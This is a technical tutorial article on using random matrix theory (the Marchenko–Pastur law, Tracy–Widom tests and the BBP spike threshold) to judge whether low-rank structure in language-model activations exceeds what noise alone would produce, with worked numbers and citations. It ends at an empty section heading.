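# Random-matrix null models for testing whether low-rank structure in neural network activations is real

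## What does it mean to say that activations have low-rank structure?

A neural network computes its output in layers, and the state of the computation at each layer is a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, an open large language model from Meta, has 4,096 of these numbers per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers often report that a large language model's activations occupy far fewer dimensions than the layer offers, or that a few directions dominate the rest, and they call this low-rank structure. But they always work from a finite sample, and a finite sample of vectors with no structure can look much the same. To check for this, researchers can use random matrix theory, the branch of mathematics that describes the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, to work out what their analysis would return on structureless data and compare that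 with their actual result.

### From activations to a spectrum

An activation vector is the list of d numbers that one layer produces for one token or prompt. Stacking n of these vectors as rows gives an activation matrix with n rows and d columns. Researchers usually study this matrix with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the rows vary most. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) sets out the steps.

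The first step is centring, which means subtracting each column's mean from that column, so that the analysis concerns how activations differ from one another rather than where they sit on average. If this step is skipped, which is easy to do, the analysis may find one dominant direction that is only the average. For example, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how alike the outputs of language models are, notes that the mean direction dominates the uncentred spectrum of its text embeddings.

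Write X for the centred activation matrix. The sample covariance is the d by d matrix

$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}X^\top X,$$

whose diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate and whose other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. For any direction a (a vector of length one), the variance of the activations along a is $a^\top S a$. The direction that maximises this is an eigenvector of S, a vector that S merely stretches: $Sa = \lambda a$. The stretching factor λ, its eigenvalue, is exactly the variance along a. The direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first is another eigenvector, and so on until there are d of them. Their eigenvalues in decreasing order, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, make up the spectrum.

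The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, and saying that a direction "explains" a share of the variance means only that its eigenvalue is that share of the total. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% of the total variance as a common but subjective cutoff for deciding how many components to keep. In one of their examples, which uses nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth, the first two components explain over 95% of the variance, and the first corresponds roughly to tooth size.

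Many papers on neural networks report singular values instead of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are the stretching factors of the matrix X, and they give the same information because $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2/(n-1)$. The square matters when reading a plot, since a direction whose singular value is a tenth of the largest has only a hundredth of the top direction's variance.

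All of this describes the sample covariance S, computed from the n vectors at hand. The population covariance Σ is what we would get from unlimited independent samples of the same input distribution. Claims about a network are nearly always about Σ, but the researcher has only S. Johnstone and Paul (2018) stress in *PCA in High Dimensions* that the two must be distinguished. The eigenvalues of S converge to those of Σ as n grows with d fixed, but they need not be close when n and d are of similar size.

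### Three claims that share a name

Taken literally, low rank means low exact rank, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. If the rank is r, every centred activation vector lies in one r-dimensional subspace. People rarely mean this, because a single additional nonzero eigenvalue raises the exact rank by one, however tiny it is, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*.

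What people usually mean is that the effective dimension is small, and there are several ways to define that. The participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio (PR) equals D when D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes it, so it works as a soft count of dimensions. However, the data need not lie within a subspace of that dimension. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work in which the top PR directions typically explain 70–80% of the variance.

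The main alternative is the entropy-based effective rank of Roy and Vetterli. Turn the eigenvalues into shares $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j \lambda_j$, compute the Shannon entropy of the shares, and take its exponential:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Some authors apply this formula to the eigenvalues and others to the singular values, and the choice changes the answer. Take three spectra of four eigenvalues, each with a total variance of 12:

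| Eigenvalues | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Variance explained by the first direction | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 4 | 1.71 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 2 | 4 | 2.31 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 2 | 4 | 3.46 |

In the last column, the eigenvalues have one share of 3/4 and three of 1/12, so the participation ratio is 144/84, or 43% of the four available dimensions. The singular values are in the proportion 3, 1, 1, 1, so they have one share of 1/2 and three of 1/6. These shares are much more even, and the measure that uses them gives 87%. The measures agree whenever the nonzero eigenvalues are equal and differ otherwise.

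The term "effective rank" has several definitions, so a reported value means little without its formula. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses the term for the participation ratio. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) collects other definitions, including the stable rank, which compares all the singular values with the largest, and a count based on the elbow in the singular value curve.

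*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measures the vectors that attention layers, which move information between tokens, add to a transformer's running state (the residual stream). It reports an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension for these vectors, against around 90% for the residual stream and for the outputs of the other main type of layer, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The paper calculates effective rank from singular values. Using eigenvalues would give lower figures for the same activations, because squaring makes any uneven spectrum more uneven. With a full dimension of 4,096, 60% is still about 2,500 dimensions, so the attention outputs are low-rank only in comparison with the residual stream and MLP outputs.

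The remaining claim is that a few directions stand out from a background. Johnstone and Paul discuss its standard formal version, the spiked model, in which the population covariance is a flat background plus a small number K of special directions $u_k$:

$$\Sigma = \sigma^2 I + \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k u_k u_k^\top.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the background variance and $h_k$ is the extra variance along $u_k$. A population eigenvalue that rises above $\sigma^2$ is called a spike. In an electrocardiogram, for example, each heartbeat might be the average beat, plus a few modes of variation with random strength, plus measurement noise.

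The spectrum 9, 1, 1, 1 has both a spike and a small effective dimension, but in high dimensions a spectrum can have either property without the other, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. If one eigenvalue is 9 and the other 4,095 are 1, the spike is still nine times the background, yet it explains only 0.2% of the variance, and the participation ratio is about 4,033 out of 4,096. If instead each of the 4,096 eigenvalues is 2% smaller than the one before it, the participation ratio is about 99, which is small compared with 4,096, but the spectrum has no gap and no background for a direction to stand out from.

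### What would make the structure real

"Real" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the structure is present in the population and not only in the sample, that learning produced it rather than the network's architecture or the statistics of its inputs, or that the network uses it. A spectrum alone can only help determine whether the structure is present in the population, and even that requires something to compare it with.

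Suppose a researcher draws 200 vectors in 4,000 dimensions, with each coordinate an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance one. The population covariance is the identity matrix, so all 4,000 eigenvalues equal 1, the variance is the same in every direction, and the participation ratio is 4,000. The researcher then runs PCA on the sample. Two hundred vectors span at most 200 dimensions, and centring removes one more because the centred vectors sum to zero. The sample covariance therefore has at most 199 nonzero eigenvalues, and fewer than 5% of the dimensions "explain" all of the variance. The participation ratio is also at most 199, because it never exceeds the rank. These figures are correct for the sample but far from the population values.

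The number of observations often limits the rank of a data set. Jolliffe and Cadima cite a genomics data set with 59 observations of 21,225 variables, in which at most 58 components account for all the variance. An interpretability study that takes one activation vector from each of 200 prompts has the same kind of limit. Collecting more vectors than dimensions removes the limit but leaves a milder problem, because sampling alone spreads out eigenvalues that are equal in the population.

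The remedy is a null model, which specifies how to generate data without the claimed structure. The researcher generates data from it with the same n and d, applies the same centring and PCA, and computes the statistic the claim is based on. Sometimes a formula can replace this simulation. The researcher then compares the result with the value from the real activations. With 200 prompts and a layer of width 4,000, a rank of 199 is no evidence of low-rank structure, because independent Gaussian noise also gives 199. A participation ratio of 12 would be far below what that noise produces, but it would be evidence only against that particular null model, because independent coordinates with very unequal variances would also give a low ratio.

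For the attention result, Wang and colleagues used 10 million activation vectors, roughly 2,400 per dimension. They also repeated the calculation for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B on five different sets of 10 million tokens, and the effective rank came out at 2,523 with a standard deviation of 0.4. These repeats rule out chance variation, but they cannot reveal an error that they all share. For example, five fresh batches of 200 Gaussian vectors would all give a rank of 199 because each batch is so small. The large number of vectors per dimension protects the attention result from this problem. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so 10 million of them provide less information than 10 million independent draws, but the sample is still much larger than it needs to be. It therefore seems fair to accept that the population spectrum is uneven.

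Low-rank activations are not necessarily a result of training, because architecture can impose low rank by itself. An attention layer consists of parallel units called heads, each of which writes its output through a narrow matrix. In a layer of width 4,096 with 32 heads, the output of a single head has rank at most 128, whether or not the weights have been trained. For the layer as a whole, Wang and colleagues trace much of the unevenness in the spectrum to the output projection, the matrix that carries the heads' results back into the residual stream, and they suggest that the heads' subspaces overlap. This locates the source of the low dimension within the layer but doesn't show whether training produced it, since an untrained transformer also has heads and an output projection. The natural comparison is therefore with the spectrum of the same architecture before training.

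The effective dimension of activations also depends on the input text. In the same paper, the residual stream in the middle of Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, has an effective dimension of 3,140 on a broad Chinese corpus and 2,000 on code from GitHub, with identical weights. On the code, the attention output has a higher effective dimension than the residual stream, at 2,410, which reverses the ordering in the paper's main result.

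To find out whether a network uses the structure, one has to intervene on it or try to decode information from it. Wang and colleagues intervened by replacing a layer's activations with their projection onto the top singular directions. Deleting the activations entirely worsens language modelling performance, and they measured how much of that loss the projection recovered. For attention outputs, 39.1% of the dimensions, about 1,600, were enough to recover over 99% of the loss. For the residual stream, it took 96.9%. So the residual stream's low-variance directions matter to the model's predictions, which the eigenvalues alone could not have shown.

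*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (Santoso, Fadil and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a representation's spectrum can fail to reflect how much information it holds about a text. A hypothetical encoder receives a sentence together with unrelated Gaussian noise and outputs only the noise. Its representation has a perfectly flat spectrum and full effective rank, but contains no information about the sentence. The paper's experiments with trained text encoders show a less extreme version. Two encoders had nearly identical effective ranks, yet when the researchers tried to recover the original text from heavily corrupted input, recall was 13.5% for one and 98.8% for the other. This difference was not visible in the spectra, though the low recall does not prove that the information was gone, since the readout may have been too weak to recover it.

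## What eigenvalues does pure noise produce?

In the simplest null model, the activation matrix is pure noise, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and the same variance σ². The population variance is then the same in every direction, so all d eigenvalues of the population covariance equal σ². The sample eigenvalues still differ, often widely. Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, drew ten samples of ten independent Gaussian variables with variance one and got sample eigenvalues ranging from 3.07 down to 0.003. The three largest explained 75% of the sample variance, enough to pass the common 70% cutoff.

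The sample eigenvalues of pure noise differ from its true variance partly because PCA fits its directions to the data. Suppose we have $n = 16{,}384$ noise vectors, each with 4,096 Gaussian coordinates of variance one. Along a direction fixed in advance, the sample variance will be within a few percent of 1, because its standard error is $\sqrt{2/n}$, or about 1%. But the first principal component is the direction with the greatest sample variance in the whole 4,096-dimensional space, and its sample variance is about 2.25.

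We can estimate the spread of the eigenvalues from the errors in the sample covariance S. Each off-diagonal entry should be zero, and its error is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.008, but each row has 4,095 of these errors, and their squares add up to about d/n = 0.25. For a symmetric matrix, the squared entries and the squared eigenvalues have the same sum, so the average squared eigenvalue is about 1 + d/n. Since the average eigenvalue is about 1, the variance of the eigenvalues is about d/n, the aspect ratio γ. Here γ is 0.25, so the standard deviation is about 0.5. Adding samples shrinks each error, but adding dimensions creates more errors, so the spread disappears only if n grows much faster than d.

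### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Marchenko and Pastur derived the full distribution of these eigenvalues in 1967. Fleermann and Kirsch (2022), in *Proof Methods in Random Matrix Theory*, prove the law under these conditions:

- All the entries of the activation matrix are independent, both within a row and between rows.
- Every entry has mean zero and the same variance σ².
- The moments are bounded: for each power q, the average of $|x|^q$ stays below a limit that applies to all the entries.
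- n and d both grow, and d/n approaches a fixed positive number γ.

The entries don't have to be Gaussian. Under these conditions, the histogram of the eigenvalues of $S = X^\top X/n$ approaches the density

$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\sigma^2\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2(1\pm\sqrt{\gamma})^2,$$

between the edges $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$. This band is the bulk, and $\lambda_+$ is the bulk edge. If γ is greater than 1, the area under the curve is only 1/γ, and the remaining fraction, 1 − 1/γ, consists of eigenvalues that are exactly zero, as in the earlier example of 200 vectors in 4,000 dimensions. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes almost no difference in large samples. Nor does centring affect the bulk, since, as Fleermann and Kirsch note, it changes S only by a matrix of rank one.

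For a layer of width 4,096 with σ² = 1 and n = 16,384 samples, γ is 0.25 and √γ is 0.5, so the band runs from 0.25 to 2.25. The top of the band is nine times the bottom, and about 140 of the 4,096 eigenvalues exceed 2, twice the true variance. This spread occurs even with four samples per dimension, which many researchers would consider enough.

With n = 1,024, γ is 4 and √γ is 2. The nonzero eigenvalues now lie between 1 and 9, and the other 3,072 eigenvalues are zero (3,073 after centring). The 1,024 nonzero eigenvalues sum to about 4,096, so they average about 4. The sample variance is therefore too high along almost every direction that PCA returns, and it is zero along the remaining three quarters of the directions.

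The two bands have the same shape because $X^\top X$ and $XX^\top$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Transposing the second matrix gives 4,096 samples in 1,024 dimensions, with an aspect ratio of 0.25 and a band from 0.25 to 2.25. Dividing by 1,024 instead of 4,096 multiplies both edges of this band by four.

### A derivation of the law

The law follows from a short calculation with matrix inverses. The steps below lead to the same quadratic equation as *A short proof of the Marchenko-Pastur theorem* (2015). Set σ² = 1, write $x_i$ for the i-th activation vector, and define

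$$G = (S - zI)^{-1}, \qquad m(z) = \frac{1}{d}\operatorname{tr} G = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{\lambda_j - z},$$

where z is a complex number. The matrix G is called the resolvent, and m is the Stieltjes transform of the spectrum. If z = λ + iε with a tiny positive ε, the imaginary part of each term is a narrow peak centred on one eigenvalue. The imaginary part of m, divided by π, is therefore a smoothed histogram of the eigenvalues, and finding m is enough to find the density.

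Since $(S - zI)G = I$ and $S = \frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, taking the trace gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^\top G\, x_i - z\,d\,m = d.$$

The terms in the sum are awkward because G itself depends on $x_i$. Let $G_i$ be the resolvent computed without the i-th vector, and let $q_i = x_i^\top G_i x_i$. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse after a rank-one change, gives

$$x_i^\top G\, x_i = \frac{q_i}{1+q_i/n}.$$

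This is where the assumptions come in. Because the rows are independent, $G_i$ is unrelated to $x_i$. Because the coordinates of $x_i$ are independent with variance one, the average of $q_i$ is the trace of $G_i$. And because the moments are bounded, $q_i$ stays close to its average when d is large. Leaving out one vector among thousands barely changes the trace, so $q_i$ is approximately $d\,m$. Substituting this and dividing by d leaves

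$$\frac{m}{1+\gamma m} - zm = 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma z m^2 + (z+\gamma-1)m + 1 = 0.$$

The discriminant of this quadratic, $(z-\lambda_-)(z-\lambda_+)$, is negative exactly when z lies between the two edges. This is where m has an imaginary part and the density is positive. Solving for m and dividing its imaginary part by π gives the Marchenko–Pastur density.

Fleermann and Kirsch also prove the law by computing the average of each power of the eigenvalues. Their formula gives 1 + γ for the average squared eigenvalue, which matches the result of adding up the errors in S.

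### How far the largest eigenvalue strays

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the fraction of eigenvalues in each interval, so it would still hold if a handful of them lay far outside the band. To decide whether one large eigenvalue is surprising, we need to know how the largest eigenvalue of pure noise varies from sample to sample. Johnstone solved this problem for Gaussian entries. With S divided by n as above, his centring and scaling constants are

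$$\mu = \frac{(\sqrt{n-1}+\sqrt{d})^2}{n}, \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{n-1}+\sqrt{d}}{n}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\right)^{1/3}.$$

As n and d grow, the distribution of $(\lambda_1/\sigma^2 - \mu)/s$ approaches the Tracy–Widom law of order 1, a lopsided bell curve with mean −1.21, standard deviation 1.27, and 95% of its probability below 0.98. Tracy and Widom derived this law for the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric Gaussian matrix, and software computes it from the solution of a differential equation. If n is smaller than d, n and d swap places in the formulas for $\mu$ and $s$, but the division by n stays the same. El Karoui (2008), in *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance*, proved that the result also holds when one dimension grows much faster than the other, so it applies to a few hundred prompts in a very wide layer.

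Johnstone's test compares the largest eigenvalue with a cutoff from this distribution. The null hypothesis is that all the population eigenvalues equal σ². *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, a later review by Johnstone, gives an example with n = d = 10 and a largest eigenvalue of 4.25. This is above the bulk edge of 4, but pure noise gives a value above 4.25 about 6% of the time, so crossing the edge in such a small sample is weak evidence against the null hypothesis.

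For activation matrices of realistic size, the cutoff lies almost on the edge:

| Width 4,096, σ² = 1 | n = 16,384 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk edge | 2.25 | 9 |
| Average largest eigenvalue | 2.246 | 8.958 |
| 95% cutoff | 2.253 | 9.032 |
| 99% cutoff | 2.257 | 9.067 |

The fluctuations shrink in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$, faster than the $n^{-1/2}$ of an ordinary average. Johnstone attributes this to eigenvalue repulsion. The joint probability density of the eigenvalues contains the difference between every pair as a factor, so it falls to zero when two coincide. This makes close pairs rare and limits how far any one eigenvalue can move by itself.

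The approximation is accurate even for tiny matrices. In 10,000 simulated draws of a 5 by 5 matrix, Johnstone found that the largest eigenvalue fell below the nominal 95% cutoff 94.8% of the time. Ma (2008), in *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limit for the largest eigenvalue*, proved that slightly different constants make the error shrink faster as the matrix grows. Johnstone's review suggests using n − ½ and d − ½ in the constants, which moves the cutoff by less than 0.0001 for 16,384 samples in 4,096 dimensions.

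Small errors in the test's assumptions can cause many more false positives than chance alone. With 16,384 samples, the 95% cutoff is only about 0.003, or 0.14%, above the edge. If the researcher assumes a noise variance of 1 but the true value is 1.002, the test rejects pure noise about 25% of the time instead of 5%. If the true value is 1.005, it rejects about 80% of the time. Overstating the sample size has a similar effect. If the noise spectrum matches that of 16,220 independent vectors, 1% fewer than the nominal number, the test rejects about half the time. No one knows a layer's noise variance to within 0.2%, or its number of independent tokens to within 1%, so a small Tracy–Widom p-value on activations is weak evidence of structure by itself.

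Johnstone's own application shows how to interpret a rejection. He analysed 162 recordings of one speech sound, each represented by its power at 256 frequencies. Three eigenvalues were obviously large. To test the fourth, he estimated the noise variance from the remaining eigenvalues, which gave a 99% cutoff of 1,768 (without dividing by n). The fourth eigenvalue was 3,447, and the eigenvalues down to the twelfth also failed the test. He concluded that the variances were not equal. The test can't establish that speech has twelve special directions, because frequencies with different noise levels could produce the same excess. The recordings also came from only about 50 men, so the rows were probably not independent.

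The test can also miss real structure. *Application of Random Matrix Theory in High-Dimensional Statistics* (2024) reports that the test reliably detects a spike whose variance is more than 1 + √γ times the background, but that the largest eigenvalue can look like noise when the spike is weaker.

### Unequal variances and correlated samples

Real activations have coordinates with different variances, so a flat population spectrum is rarely a plausible null model. Marchenko and Pastur's result also covers the general case. Suppose the population covariance has eigenvalues $t_1, \dots, t_d$, and each activation vector is $\Sigma^{1/2}$ times a vector of independent entries with variance one. The Stieltjes transform of the sample spectrum then approximately satisfies

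$$m(z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{1}{t_j\,(1-\gamma-\gamma z\,m(z)) - z}.$$

This is the Marchenko–Pastur equation. If every $t_j$ is 1, it reduces to the quadratic above. Otherwise m usually has no explicit formula, but solving the equation numerically at points just above the real axis gives the density.

*A local moment estimator of the spectrum* (2013) also gives a second form, often called the Silverstein equation, which uses the Stieltjes transform v of the n by n matrix $XX^\top/n$:

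$$z = -\frac{1}{v} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{t_j}{1+t_j v}.$$

The bulk edge is easy to find from this form. It is the smallest value of the right-hand side for $v$ between $-1/t_{\max}$ and 0, where $t_{\max}$ is the largest population eigenvalue.

If half of the coordinates in the layer with 16,384 samples have variance 0.9 and half have variance 1.1, the edge moves from 2.25 to about 2.29, even though the coordinates are still independent and their average variance is still 1. That shift is about 13 times the gap between the original edge and Johnstone's cutoff. With variances of 0.5 and 1.5, the edge moves to about 2.83. A researcher who used the flat law would then count every eigenvalue between 2.25 and 2.83 as an outlier, although these eigenvalues reflect only unequal noise.

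One response is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. This equalises the variances but leaves correlations between coordinates in place. Johnstone warns that his theorem does not directly apply to standardised data. He suggests rescaling each standardised column by an independent random length, drawn from the distribution of a Gaussian column's length, and testing the result.

The generalised equation takes a population spectrum as input, and the researcher has to justify the choice. A sufficiently flexible population spectrum can reproduce almost any sample spectrum, so a good match after fitting one to the data proves very little. The equation gives a useful null model only if the population spectrum is obtained another way, such as from the measured variances of the individual coordinates.

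The same equation applies when samples are correlated. Since $X^\top X$ and $XX^\top$ share their nonzero eigenvalues, we can transpose the matrix and treat the correlations between rows as the population covariance. When the rows are correlated and the population eigenvalues are also unequal, the equation becomes a coupled pair. *On the Marčenko-Pastur Law for Linear Time Series* (Liu, Aue and Paul, 2015) derives this pair for a broad class of time series.

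### Which kinds of noise the law covers

The Marchenko–Pastur law holds for many distributions of the entries, a property called universality. For example, *On the Spectral Norms of Pseudo-Wigner and Related Matrices* (2017) states the law for matrices of random signs. Filling our 16,384 by 4,096 matrix with +1s and −1s chosen by coin flips would again give a band from 0.25 to 2.25. The same paper cites a theorem by Péché that extends universality to the largest eigenvalues for a wide family of entry distributions. So non-Gaussian activations are not, by themselves, a reason to reject the law.

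Dependence between entries is more serious. *On the universality of spectral limit for random matrices* (2013) extends the law to some dependent entries, called martingale differences, whose average is zero whatever the values of the entries before them. But the law can fail even when entries are uncorrelated. Suppose we multiply each row of independent noise by its own random factor, so that half the rows have variance 0.5 and half have variance 1.5. The entries remain uncorrelated and the population covariance is still the identity, but with 16,384 samples the bulk edge rises from 2.25 to about 2.48. Activation vectors whose lengths vary from token to token could have the same effect.

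Universality also fails for very heavy tails, first at the edge and then in the bulk. Johnstone cites a theorem by Bai and colleagues that the largest eigenvalue converges to the edge only if the entries have a finite fourth moment. A single extreme entry can push the largest eigenvalue past the edge while hardly changing the rest of the spectrum. If one entry of the 16,384 by 4,096 matrix is 200, it adds 200²/16,384, or about 2.4, to a diagonal entry of S that would otherwise be about 1. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so it must be at least about 3.4, well above the edge of 2.25.

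## When does a real direction stand out from the noise?

Suppose that the noise now contains one real direction. In the simplest spiked model, activations have variance 1 in every direction except one, u, along which the variance is ℓ. The extra variance, h = ℓ − 1, might come from a feature that the network represents along u. It would be natural to expect PCA to find u in a large sample whenever ℓ is greater than 1. But when n and d are both large, the largest sample eigenvalue responds to the spike only if

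$$\ell > 1+\sqrt{\gamma}.$$

Below this threshold, the largest eigenvalue sits at the bulk edge, exactly as in pure noise, and the first principal component is almost at right angles to u. Above it, one eigenvalue leaves the bulk and becomes an outlier. Its position, and the angle θ between the first principal component and u, are approximately

$$\lambda = \ell\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{\ell-1}\right), \qquad \cos^2\theta = \frac{1-\gamma/(\ell-1)^2}{1+\gamma/(\ell-1)}.$$

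The squared cosine is 1 if PCA finds u exactly and 0 if it finds nothing of u. For a layer of width 4,096, the formulas give:

| True variance ℓ | Outlier, n = 16,384 | Squared cosine | Outlier, n = 1,024 | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.60 | none | 0 |
| 3 | 3.375 | 0.83 | none | 0 |
| 4 | 4.33 | 0.90 | 9.33 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 10.28 | 0.97 | 14.44 | 0.66 |

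The threshold is 1.5 with 16,384 samples (γ = 0.25) and 3 with 1,024 samples (γ = 4).

Statisticians call this switch the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), who proved it for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, established the threshold and the outlier's position for real and non-Gaussian data at every aspect ratio, provided the underlying independent entries have a finite fourth moment. Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for a large dimensional spiked covariance model*, showed that the eigenvectors of Gaussian data also go through a transition.

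The predictions are close to simulated results at ordinary sample sizes. Baik and Silverstein drew 1,000 samples in 2,000 dimensions, with two spikes of variance 3 and 4, for which the formula predicts outliers at 6 and 6.67. Gaussian data gave 5.85 and 6.40, and data built from random signs gave 6.01 and 6.73. As this example suggests, each spike above the threshold produces its own outlier, whose position depends only on that spike's variance.

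### Total variance and excess variance

Texts state the threshold either for the total variance ℓ along the direction, which must exceed 1 + √γ, or for its excess over the noise variance, h, which must exceed √γ. If the noise variance is σ² rather than 1, both thresholds are multiplied by σ². Cocco, Monasson and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks*, use the excess and write the condition as γ < h². Papers that work with singular values use the square root of the excess-variance threshold. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, add a fixed low-rank matrix to a noise matrix and prove that the low-rank matrix's singular values must pass a threshold to affect the largest singular values of the sum. For the noise considered here, after dividing the activation matrix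 by √n, that threshold is $\gamma^{1/4}$.

*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026), a summary of a master's thesis, mixes the two conventions by defining spike strength as the excess variance but giving the threshold for the total, σ²(1 + √γ). With 16,384 samples and noise variance 1, this rule would require an excess of 1.5 instead of 0.5. It would therefore predict no outlier for a direction with total variance ℓ = 2, which produces one at 2.5. The error doesn't affect the thesis's compression method, because it selects eigenvalues by comparing them with the bulk edge rather than this threshold.

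The threshold is also lower than the bulk edge. With 16,384 samples, the edge is 2.25, but a direction with a true variance of 2 produces an outlier because sampling noise pushes its variance in PCA above the edge.

### Where the threshold comes from

In *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, Nadler (2008) derives the formulas for d = n with elementary linear algebra. The same steps work for any aspect ratio.

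Rotate the coordinates so that u is the first axis. The remaining d − 1 coordinates contain only noise, and their sample covariance has eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ that follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Rotating these coordinates as well, to make their block diagonal, gives a matrix with nonzero entries only in its first row, its first column and its diagonal:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} a & b_2 & \cdots & b_d \\ b_2 & \lambda_2 & & \\ \vdots & & \ddots & \\ b_d & & & \lambda_d \end{pmatrix}.$$

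The corner entry a is the sample variance along u, which is close to ℓ. The entry $b_j$ is the sample covariance between the activations along u and those along the j-th noise direction. It is nonzero only by chance, and its square averages $\ell\lambda_j/n$.

An eigenvalue λ of such a matrix satisfies

$$\lambda - a = \sum_j \frac{b_j^2}{\lambda-\lambda_j}.$$

Replacing a and $b_j^2$ by their averages turns this into

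$$\lambda = \ell\,\bigl(1+\gamma T\bigr), \qquad T = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda-\lambda_j}.$$

Since T equals $-1-\lambda m(\lambda)$, where m is the Stieltjes transform of the noise spectrum, the quadratic equation behind the Marchenko–Pastur law gives a second relation:

$$\lambda = \frac{(1+T)(1+\gamma T)}{T}.$$

Equating the two expressions for λ gives ℓ = (1 + T)/T, so T = 1/(ℓ − 1). Substituting this into the first expression gives the outlier's position.

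The threshold appears because T decreases as λ rises from the bulk edge, so its largest value above the bulk is 1/√γ, at the edge. An outlier therefore requires 1/(ℓ − 1) < 1/√γ, or equivalently ℓ > 1 + √γ. For a weaker spike, the equation has no solution above the edge.

The matrix also gives the direction. Before we scale it to length one, its top eigenvector has an entry of 1 along u and an entry of $b_j/(\lambda-\lambda_j)$ along each noise direction. Hence

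$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j b_j^2/(\lambda-\lambda_j)^2},$$

and differentiating the relation between λ and T gives the formula for the squared cosine. The same chance correlations that raise the eigenvalue also tilt the eigenvector away from u.

### How much of an outlier is signal

An outlier overstates the variance of the direction that caused it. The overstatement is γℓ/(ℓ − 1), and Johnstone and Paul point out that it never falls below γ, however strong the spike. With 1,024 samples, a spike of variance 4 appears at 9.33, more than twice its true value. They also give the formula that reverses the bias:

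$$\ell = \frac{(\lambda+1-\gamma)+\sqrt{(\lambda+1-\gamma)^2-4\lambda}}{2}.$$

For λ = 9.33 and γ = 4, this returns 4. It applies only to eigenvalues above the bulk edge and assumes flat noise with variance 1. For noise with a different variance σ², the researcher divides λ by σ² first and multiplies the result by σ².

Correcting the eigenvalue leaves the direction of the first principal component unchanged. In the same example, the squared cosine between the component and u is 0.24, so they are about 61 degrees apart and 76% of the component's squared length is noise. According to Johnstone and Paul, when the data are Gaussian, the noise part points in a uniformly random direction at right angles to u. A researcher who interpreted the component by its largest coordinates would mostly be interpreting noise, even though the outlier comes from a real direction.

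The population variance along any fixed direction at angle θ to u is $1 + h\cos^2\theta$. If the researcher kept the first principal component fixed and measured the variance of fresh activations along it, the result would therefore be about 1.71, compared with 9.33 in the original sample and 4 along the true direction. The best replacement for an inflated eigenvalue therefore depends on its purpose. Johnstone and Paul report that undoing the bias is optimal for one common measure of error in the estimated covariance, the operator norm, but that a smaller value is better under other measures. *James–Stein for the leading eigenvector* adds that methods which adjust only the eigenvalues keep the noisy sample eigenvectors, and that prior information about the true direction can sometimes correct them.

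When the sample is very small, the estimated direction can be inaccurate even for a strong spike. If a layer of width 4,000 is sampled on 200 prompts, γ is 20. A direction with 21 times the background variance then produces an outlier at 42, well above the bulk edge of about 30, but the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is only 0.475. For strong spikes, the formula reduces to roughly 1/(1 + γ/h), which agrees with the finding in *The statistics and mathematics of high dimension low sample size* that accuracy depends on the dimension divided by the product of sample size and spike size.

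The outlier's position also varies from sample to sample. For Gaussian data, its standard deviation above the threshold is about

$$\ell\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(1-\frac{\gamma}{(\ell-1)^2}\right)}.$$

For the spike of variance 4 with 1,024 samples, the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.13, so the expected position of 9.33 is only about two standard deviations above the 99% cutoff of 9.07 for pure noise. *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models* (2018) shows that for non-Gaussian data, these fluctuations also depend on the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are.

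### Real directions that PCA misses

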